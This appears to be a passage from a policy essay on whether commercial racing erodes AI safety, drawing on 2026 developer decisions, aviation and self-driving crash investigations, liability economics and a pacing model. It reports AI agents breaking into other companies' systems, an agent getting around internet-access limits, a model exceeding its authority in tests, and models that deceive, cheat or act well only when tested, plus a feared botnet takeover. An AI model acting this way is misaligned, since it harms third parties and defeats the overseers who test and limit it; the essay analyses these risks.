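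In the same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both accounts could be accurate. Software can run a fixed set of tests much faster than people can, but it is less likely to reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI found this out when it released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o later that month.

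Of these examples, only the shorter tests are something a developer did to a model. A weaker promise makes it easier to cut a precaution later, but doesn't show that anyone has cut one.

### A refusal with a visible price

While Anthropic was relaxing its policy on pauses, it was also refusing a demand from the US Defense Department, one of its most powerful customers, to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

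*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, in response, President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic and found that the government had retaliated against it. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company has told investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts.

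Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, Axios reported. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left the military a lot of discretion. This fits the race models, in which a careful company turns down business and a rival takes it. Anthropic did gain something from refusing, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts.

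Outsiders can check this case of restraint more easily than the others, since government orders and court rulings document both the refusal and the punishment. It is less useful as evidence about loss of control because the dispute was mostly about what people might do with Claude, although autonomous weapons also raise the question of whether people can control them.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

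Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it published in October, describes a company with some protection from shareholder pressure to move faster. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the voting power on matters that go to a general vote, so outside investors can't outvote them.

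How well this works depends on the founders. Mowshowitz notes that they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He thinks the trust looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety.

The risk section of the prospectus supports the second link in the argument, at least as a description of incentives. Yeni Şafak quotes Anthropic's warning that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't accept the same limits. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports a further warning that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave the company behind its rivals. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the directors' wider duties may conflict with financial performance and lower the value of the shares.

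The filing doesn't put a price on any of this, but its revenue figures suggest how much a delay could cost. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the latest quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week, and more than 80% of it came from models less than six months old. If a new model would raise sales by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would cost nearly $800 million. The 10% is only for illustration, and the loss would be larger if customers left for a rival and didn't come back.

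Anthropic also has costs that don't fall when it slows down. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay regardless of business conditions. This makes a long pause financially risky, but a short one may cost less than those commitments suggest, because the company can use chips that aren't training a new model to serve customers.

### The model that Anthropic held back

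In April 2026, Anthropic said its model Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public. In a post on X six months later, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The blog Tech Trenches, which quotes the post, generally scorns Anthropic's warnings.

Anthropic held back a profitable model while its rivals went on competing, and did so before any of the summer's break-ins became public. That is good evidence against the claim that developers always yield to pressure. It would be stronger if outsiders could tell how much Anthropic lost by the delay. The company's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter, when it was still withholding Mythos for most of the period, and growth slowed to 45% in the third. But Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to other causes, including customers'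 dislike of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. The estimate of the lost lead comes from Amodei himself.

The limits didn't work perfectly either. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

### OpenAI stops, restarts and stops again

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in August in the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, its main rival, couldn't take full advantage because it was slowing down too. After discovering its own breaches, Anthropic suspended some security tests and the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning.

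OpenAI was racing again by the second week of September. *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes online rumours that Anthropic had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. OpenAI responded by setting its latest internal model to work on the problem and soon claimed a solution, the contested Navier-Stokes result. Researchers called each other in excitement, and people inside the company saw the result as a victory in a commercial race.

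The episode is vivid evidence that developers respond to competition, because a rumour about a rival quickly changed what OpenAI did with its most capable model. It doesn't show that anyone skipped a test or ignored a warning to get there first, and the Journal doesn't claim this, so it is weak evidence about whether developers give up safety for speed. Mathematicians also raced each other for prizes long before there were AI companies.

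The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused work again later that month, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access on 20 September. The pause covered training and other work that let its most capable models use tools, and OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its extra safeguards. On 28 September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its own researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests.

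This time a rival did move ahead. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Mowshowitz later judged it clearly the best model available. OpenAI's annualized revenue then stayed flat for two months. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have contributed, but so may Opus 5.5 and falling prices across the industry. OpenAI would also have had trouble selling an agent that ignored its limits, so shelving it may have cost the company less than withholding a model that customers could trust.

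Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access to it at first. This is the weakest of these cases, because companies often give a new product to a few customers first and Google may have had little to lose. Mowshowitz, writing while Argon was still under evaluation, thought it was almost certainly no match for Opus 5.5.

### Six weeks before training, two weeks after

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

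Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff had already switched to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, were about to follow. Those 100 are only about 2% of the company's roughly 5,300 employees, but many of the staff who had already switched came from teams that make models more capable. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

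Mathur reports Amodei's view that a six-week delay is substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. American and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months apart, and the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that gap. In Gan's model, developers who could all slow down together would take more than four years longer to reach superhuman AI than they do when racing. Six weeks is very little by comparison, though Gan's numbers are illustrative.

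Some of the delay also served Anthropic's commercial interests. The October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, probably the same one, and attributed it to protecting the model's weights and the company's intellectual property from theft. Stolen weights would be dangerous because a thief could run the model without safeguards, and they would also help a competitor.

The other measure limits internal deployment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make later models more capable, though staff can still use it for alignment, security and safety work. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

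The earlier calculation about testing also applies to waiting. If a new model raised researchers' speed from 1.5 to 2 times what it would be without AI, two weeks without the model would set research back by half a week, and 60 to 90 days would set it back by 15 to 23 days. The present rule therefore delays research only slightly, and 14 days is not long to discover how a model behaves. But METR found that using new models was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the rule directly restricts that use, which none of the company's earlier delays did.

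Outsiders can verify very little of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new run begin, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. The blog still argues that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could check whether staff obey the 14-day rule, but the company hasn't said that they will.

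Anthropic pushed back its schedule for later frontier models, but its customers hardly noticed, because new versions of two of its models, Fable and Mythos, had come out on 9 November. Investors clearly didn't panic, as the company's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, though, so we can't tell from the rise whether investors liked the news.

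Its rivals responded with statements the same day, according to an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan. OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal for a global agreement. None of the statements described in the article included a matching delay.

### What staff say when they leave

People who have worked at a developer can see decisions that its prospectus leaves out. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, had joined earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. According to The State of AI, he told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving, which comes close to stating the second link directly. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company vested, so speaking out probably cost him money.

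David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Robinson wrote that AI companies weren't nearly careful enough. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. He wanted developers to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one human error couldn't lead to disaster.

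Robinson's account only partly supports the argument about commercial pressure. A company might neglect to hire experts in aviation safety because it is in a hurry, or because the software engineers running it never thought of it. He also said in an interview that alignment is an unsolved scientific problem, and that it isn't due to a lack of resources or effort. If he is right, more money alone won't solve it, though more time might, because he wants the new science to come before significantly more capable systems.

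Some of his former colleagues largely agreed with him. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct", and said that practices which had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. Another employee, who posts as roon, defended OpenAI's habit of releasing models in stages and learning from how people use them. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, regretted helping to spread that idea. He thought companies had used it to excuse releasing products with known flaws, which sped up releases without teaching the companies anything. These were personal replies, and OpenAI may see the matter differently.

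OpenAI also fired three safety researchers the week Robinson resigned. Mowshowitz writes that the company felt forced to fire them, and the firings alone aren't evidence of a dispute about safety.

Amodei (2026) answers Anthropic's critics in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He concedes that the company has made many mistakes, but says it has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mythos and the dispute with the Pentagon support the claim about past sacrifices. The promise to stop is much harder to assess, because the people who would have to change their minds have built a company on the belief that AI can be built safely.

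### How far can outsiders trust this record?

Most of the restraint came after something had gone wrong in public.

| Decision in 2026 | Had the developer's models already been in a public incident? | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos (February to June) | No | The release date, but not the cost |
| Anthropic refuses some military uses (February) | No | Government orders and court rulings |
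| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | Yes | Mainly OpenAI's own statements |
| OpenAI pauses again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Yes | Whether the model comes out |
| Google restricts Gemini 4 Argon (September) | Yes | Who has access |
| Anthropic delays training and adds the 14-day rule (November) | Yes | Very little, though the prospectus carries legal liability |

A company might slow down after an accident because it has learned that its models are more dangerous than it thought, or because regulators, customers and journalists are watching. So far the two explanations predict the same behaviour, but a company that had really changed its mind would stay careful once attention moved elsewhere. The two decisions Anthropic made in February are therefore especially valuable evidence, even though both were largely about misuse.

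Some sceptics suspect other motives. Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came around the time of a product launch or fundraising event, although it admits it can't prove that anyone planned this. The companies launched products and raised money so often that year that almost any announcement would have been close to one. Anthropic also had reason to play down the burden of safety in the prospectus, when it was selling shares, and to play it up in the November essay, when it was asking for regulation, yet it reported a delay of more than a month in both.

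The companies' disclosures probably still make them look more careful than they are. Developers can win praise by announcing that they delayed a model, but they have no reason to tell anybody that they dropped a test. Google reported only in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. According to KTVU, the Wall Street Journal had already asked about it. A company that can keep a break-in quiet for months could easily do the same with a shortened test.

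Testimony from people who resign has the opposite bias, because the employees who think a company is reckless are the most likely to leave and talk to reporters. At a company with 5,300 employees, about ten people would think so even if only one in 500 did. People who stay aren't neutral either, since many own shares and all have chosen to keep their jobs. Even so, some of them are very worried. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, wrote that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, according to Hindustan Times. In November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release. Amodei confirmed some of that reporting, but "many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the staff.

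The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody can observe how much longer OpenAI or Anthropic would test a model if it had no rivals, because every frontier developer has them. The closest substitute is to compare what developers do when they are ahead with what they do when they are behind. If competition is the main obstacle to safety, we would expect developers to show restraint mostly when they are ahead.

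Anthropic fits this pattern. By Amodei's account, it was several months ahead when it held back Mythos, and it had what Mowshowitz considered the best model on the market around the time it delayed training. OpenAI doesn't fit, because it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra six days after Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, when the race models would have predicted a hurried release. By then the Hugging Face break-in had already happened and state attorneys general were asking for OpenAI's documents, so the company may have considered another accident worse than a few months in second place.

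## When does the pursuit of profit make a technology safer?

An airline whose planes crash loses passengers, and a developer whose agents break into other companies' computers may lose customers. If safety were reliably profitable in this way, the argument would fail at its second link, because developers who wanted the benefits of AI would also want to pay for precautions. Older industries are a good source of evidence because they have weighed cost against safety for decades, and official investigators have published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

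### How organisations drift towards accidents

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on several decades of research into industrial risk at a Danish laboratory. He pictured an organisation's daily work as moving around inside a space bounded by bankruptcy, staff overload and accidents. Managers cut costs to stay away from bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do the job to stay away from overload. Both tend to move the work towards accidents, even though nobody has decided to be less safe.

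Backup safeguards can hide this drift. If staff at a plant neglect one of three safeguards, nothing happens, because the other two still work. Meanwhile, staff in another department may be neglecting one of those. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. People in different parts of the shipping company had made separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and docking, each trying to run their own part efficiently. Together, these decisions left the ship so vulnerable that one act was enough to sink it. Rasmussen argued that if someone had prevented that act, another would very likely have caused an accident later.

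He explained several other disasters, including Chernobyl, the same way, blaming pressure to save money in a competitive environment. Chernobyl fits this explanation badly because it was a Soviet state power station, with no shareholders and no rivals for its customers. Pressure to produce seems to be enough to cause such disasters, whether it comes from a market or a state. The model is also hard to test, because investigators can find a shortcut someone took before almost any accident.

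Rasmussen's model is more useful as a guide to what can counter pressure on safety. He expected wider safety margins to achieve little alone, because people adapt to them, as drivers may do when they get better brakes. Safety campaigns work only while they continue. He thought the most promising approach was to show people the limits of safe operation and let them practise working near them. This could also save money, since an organisation that knows its limits needs a smaller margin.

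### A fatal crash in Tempe

In March 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigated and reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other", and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. Uber hadn't programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, so it never predicted her path.

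Other safeguards could still have saved her, but Uber had weakened them too:

- After detecting an emergency, the software waited a second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm. If it could no longer avoid a crash, it didn't brake hard just to soften the impact.
- Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, to avoid interference between the two systems' radars. Later tests suggested that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.
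- Until the autumn of 2017, each car had carried two operators. Uber removed one, which allowed it to run more test cars. It said that a new tablet had made the work simple enough for one person.
- A camera filmed the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. She was streaming a television show, and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down.

Each of these decisions made the car more dependent on the other safeguards, much as Rasmussen described. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. But test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB points out that people get worse at noticing a machine's failures when they are rare.

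The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight. The division had over 1,000 staff but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. The NTSB mentioned neither competition nor a deadline in its statement of the cause, so most of these failings could have come from inexperience. The best evidence for commercial pressure is that Uber removed the second operator, which gave it more testing for the same number of staff. Fortune (2019) notes that other companies, such as Cruise, used two operators.

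Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor ordered a suspension a week later. When Uber resumed testing in December, it had brought back the second operator and changed its radars' frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on. In a simulation of the crash, Uber's new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber therefore had the means to take better precautions before the crash, but it adopted them only because someone had died.

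### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Their flight software included MCAS, a feature that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two sensors for measuring the angle of the wing to the airflow. That sensor gave false readings in both crashes. In the first crash, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to raise it.

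The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and very poor oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane. Democratic staff wrote the report after collecting about 600,000 pages of records.

The evidence of commercial pressure is much more direct for the 737 MAX. The House committee's summary, reprinted in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, describes "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with a new Airbus aircraft, which led Boeing to cut costs, keep to its schedule and avoid slowing the production line. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) adds that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at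 Boeing's request. But the summary lists the production pressure separately from the design mistakes, so it doesn't establish that a deadline led engineers to rely on one sensor.

The day before the first crash, MCAS pushed the same plane's nose down on another flight. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew which switches to turn off, and they landed safely. The captain recorded the warnings he had seen but not how the crew had solved the problem, so the next crew didn't know what to do.

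### Why did flying become safer?

Aviation as a whole has a much better record than these crashes suggest. In 1978 the United States stopped controlling which routes airlines flew and what they charged, and competition increased. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, found that fatal accidents fell from an average of 6.3 a year before the change to 3.8 after it, and passenger deaths fell from 168 a year to 122.

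Better aircraft and air traffic control were already making flying safer. These figures suggest that competition didn't undo that improvement, but they don't show that it helped. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) estimated accident risk for each year and likewise found no increase after 1978. But the government had deregulated only fares and routes, and airlines still had to meet the FAA's safety standards.

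Rose then asked whether an airline's finances affected its safety. She compared the accident rates of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. When the margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, the accident rate was 7.4% lower. For an airline with the average rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42.

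This estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the relationship was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. That makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety. The relationship was clearest among smaller airlines. The largest showed no clear effect, perhaps because the FAA watched them more closely or they could raise money more easily.

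In Rose's study, the danger came from too little profit. The same could apply to an AI developer that is losing money. OpenAI was losing money in late 2026, but unlike a small airline struggling to pay for maintenance, it could still raise billions from investors.

A later study by Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Brigham Young University reports that the airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline missed or exceeded its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. Airlines close to their goal were therefore in the most danger, perhaps because a small saving could decide whether they reached it. If AI developers behave similarly, outsiders should watch them most closely when they are close to a target.

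### The conditions that make safety pay

Aviation had several advantages that helped turn the cost of accidents into a reason to prevent them. Frontier AI has only some of them.

| Condition | Commercial aviation | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Small failures to learn from | About 29 reported incidents for every accident in the early 1980s | Many, but developers largely decide which details to publish |
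| Visible harm | Crashes are very hard to hide | One of Anthropic's breaches went unnoticed for about three months |
| Liability | Airlines and their insurers can usually pay for a crash | A catastrophe could cost more than any developer is worth |
| Independent investigators | The NTSB, with a mandate from Congress | METR, on terms agreed with the developer |
| Power to stop operations | The FAA can ground every plane of one type | The White House Accord gives nobody this power over a model |

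These conditions depend on one another. A 737 MAX had a near miss, but the lesson didn't reach the next crew. Regulators could have grounded the plane after the first crash but did so only after the second. The FAA had also delegated part of its certification work to Boeing employees, which shows that a regulator with strong formal powers can still depend on the company it regulates.

People who sue for damages in the United States cannot use reports by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as evidence. The agency's investigators can so look for causes without deciding who pays, and companies have less reason to fear their reports. OpenAI, which faced a subpoena over the Hugging Face break-in, has no such protection when it publishes an account of its own mistakes.

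Regulators also struggle to keep pace with AI. Rasmussen reports that American regulators typically need six to ten years to write detailed safety rules, while developers replace their best models within months. Lawmakers can instead impose a general duty, such as American employers' duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. Companies then work out the details, but somebody still has to judge whether they have done enough.

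### Why AI companies might follow the airlines

Customers want agents that do what they ask. A bank can't let an agent handle payments if the agent might give itself new permissions. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke them in about a fifth of runs. Anthropic had higher revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. Customers may have chosen Claude for other reasons, such as its skill at writing code, but Claude's good behaviour hasn't obviously reduced Anthropic's sales.

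Research on alignment has also made AI more useful. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, showed that people preferred the answers of a model trained on human judgements to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times its size. Even a developer that wanted only to make money would have adopted the method. But the method rewards whatever people approve of, and training on users' approval probably helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

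Dario Amodei thinks a company can deliberately spread good practices to other companies, which he calls the "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, he writes that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. But Mowshowitz says neither company has fully kept that promise, because both have secrets to protect.

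He also objects that Anthropic's attempt to build superintelligence first encourages its rivals to build it faster, and that the company could set a good example from second place. The recruits' messages may also be misleading, because someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety practices even if something else attracted them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more optimistic about ordinary commercial pressures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because organisations had to change how they worked. They argue that companies won't trust an AI system with important tasks until it has done well at less important ones. A badly misaligned system would then fail early, when it could do little harm, and developers would regularly have small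 failures to learn from.

Some of the failures in 2026 fit this account, since people contained them and the companies then improved their precautions. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had trusted them with important work. Gradual adoption by customers offers little protection against a system that can do serious harm while its developer is still testing it.

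### What customers can't reward

A buyer can reward only the safety it can observe. In 2011 Lion Air, the Indonesian airline that later suffered the first 737 MAX crash, signed a $22 billion order that included 201 of the planes. It was Boeing's largest order at the time, yet Lion Air didn't learn about the flight-control software MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals.

Misalignment could be harder to detect than a badly designed flight control. A misaligned model that could tell a test from real use might behave well whenever people seemed to be checking, and its customers would then be as satisfied as an aligned model's. A developer that spent heavily on telling the two kinds of model apart would have nothing extra to show buyers.

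Frontier models may not stay in use long enough for hidden faults to appear. The Boeing 737 MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first fatal crash. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old. An AI model does far more work in six months than an aircraft does, so common faults should appear quickly. But a fault that appears only in rare circumstances could go unnoticed until the model is replaced, and its successor might inherit the fault.

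During internal deployment, an AI system has no customers who could refuse to buy it. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on OpenAI's internal research model. Uber had likewise stopped carrying passengers in its test cars four months before one of them killed a woman who was passing by. Customers can still punish a company after they hear about an accident, but by then the harm has happened.

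### When the damage exceeds the company's value

The law can make companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to protect people who aren't their customers. But a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is considering a precaution that would lower the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. The table shows how much loss the precaution would prevent on average.

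| Damage from the accident | Value of the precaution to society | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $20 trillion | $20 billion | $1 billion |

In the last case, a $5 billion precaution would be a bargain for society, but the developer would lose $4 billion by paying for it. Its owners would lose everything in either of the larger accidents, so liability gives them no extra reason to prevent the worse one. A developer worth $50 billion would have less to lose and would value the precaution at only $50 million. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate accidents, but insurers' funds are limited too, and no court could collect damages after human extinction.

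These calculations assume that the developer pays for every accident it causes, however careful it has been. Amodei prefers the usual American approach, in which AI companies pay for harm only when they fail to take reasonable care. This can give them a stronger incentive to take precautions. Suppose the precaution reduced the chance of the $20 trillion accident from 1% to 0.9%. If the developer were always liable, its expected bill would fall from $10 billion to $9 billion. If it were liable only when careless, and the precaution counted as reasonable care, its expected bill would fall from $10 billion to zero, so spending $5 billion on the precaution would save it money.

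For liability to work, courts would have to know which precautions a careful developer takes, and developers are still finding out. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability but think regulation is also needed.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed another way around the limit. After a smaller accident that might have become a catastrophe, courts could order extra damages while the company still exists and can pay. If the developer could pay only $1 trillion of a $20 trillion loss, the other $19 trillion would fall on everyone else. An accident with a one-in-a-thousand chance of growing into that catastrophe would justify an extra $19 billion in damages. If the chance were one in a million, the extra damages would be only $19 million, and nobody can yet estimate such chances well enough to choose between the two figures.

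## Can rival companies and states slow down together?

Customers and courts put pressure on one company at a time, so a developer that takes more care than they demand can still lose ground to a rival. Rivals could avoid this by slowing down together, and they have a reason to, since a catastrophe caused by one of them would ruin the others too. If they can restrain one another, they could keep their precautions despite the pressure to cut them.

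### When slowing down together pays

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two companies that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them to. Each company chooses how fast to advance its AI, from zero to full speed, and can change its speed at any time after seeing what the other has done. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no danger while both systems stay at or below the threshold, but once the more advanced one passes it, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

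A company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate a and shrinks with its rival's at a rate b. Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.2 and time is measured in years. If both companies race, their profits grow by 20% a year. If the threshold rises at half of full speed and both companies keep level with it, their profits grow by only 10% a year, but they are safe. Racing therefore gains each company ten percentage points of growth, which is worth having only if the hazard is below 10% a year. For two companies that start level with each other and with the threshold, pacing pays more than racing when the hazard is above

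(1 − g)(a − b)

With a discount rate of 30% a year, pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1), or five times a company's current yearly profit. Racing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1), also five times, at a hazard of 10%, but only four times at a hazard of 15%. These inputs are invented, and the hazard in the formula is constant. When the danger grows as companies get further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make endless racing worth the same amount.

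### Why they might race anyway

Both companies can prefer pacing and still end up racing. If a company is slightly ahead of a rival that will never slow down, holding back at the threshold means giving up half a year's progress every year, which lowers its growth by 20 percentage points. The rival gives nothing in return, so holding back is worthwhile only if it avoids a hazard of more than 20% a year. In general, racing is stable up to a hazard of (1 − g)a.

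| Effective hazard in the example | What two companies can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Racing only |
| 10% to 20% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 20% a year | Pacing, because endless racing is no longer stable |

In the middle band, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. The band's width is (1 − g)b, so it is wider when a rival's progress hurts a company's profits more. If a were 0.6 and b were 0.4, pacing would still be worthwhile above 10%, but racing would remain stable up to 30%.

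Companies that have gone too far past the threshold may not stop. In the example, two evenly matched companies facing a hazard of 15% would both stop if safety could catch up within about a year. If it needed longer, they would keep racing, because during the wait their existing systems would still be dangerous and their profits would not grow.

These results depend on how dangerous the companies think racing is. A chief executive who puts the hazard at 1% a year would race under every assumption in the table, no matter how trustworthy the rival is. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety research moves at a fixed speed, whereas real developers can fund more of it. In their model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because companies give up less growth by keeping level with the threshold.

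### What rivals can't see

Restraint of this kind works because a company that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same. This threat is weaker if the rival finds out late. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company can hide its newest work until deploying it after a fixed delay. If the delay is six months, a company that secretly speeds up gains a lead equal to three months of work at full speed, and keeps that lead even after its rival starts racing too.

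Their formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can survive. With the numbers used above, and a constant hazard, it gives:

| Hazard | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 10.5% a year | 3 months |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | About 3 years |
| 20% or more | Any delay |

Secrecy therefore matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for about four months, which would be too long in the first row and harmless in the others.

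The formula assumes that a hidden model produces neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. But most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI used only internally, and Anthropic's unreleased models were already speeding up its research. The danger discourages cheating while the faster research encourages it, so it isn't clear whether the table is too generous or too strict.

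In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing that a rival is close makes teams more reckless, because they choose only once and can't react. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to a rival's moves, so information lets each company hold back as long as the other does. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay in getting that information.

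### From a letter to a waiting period

According to Fudenberg and Koh's references, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. In the passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked for government support for an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that deliberate pacing would need. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

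In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and said that companies must slow down. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

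He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cheating. Today's models do deceive and cheat, so he believes another year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, he is claiming that the safety threshold would rise during the delay.

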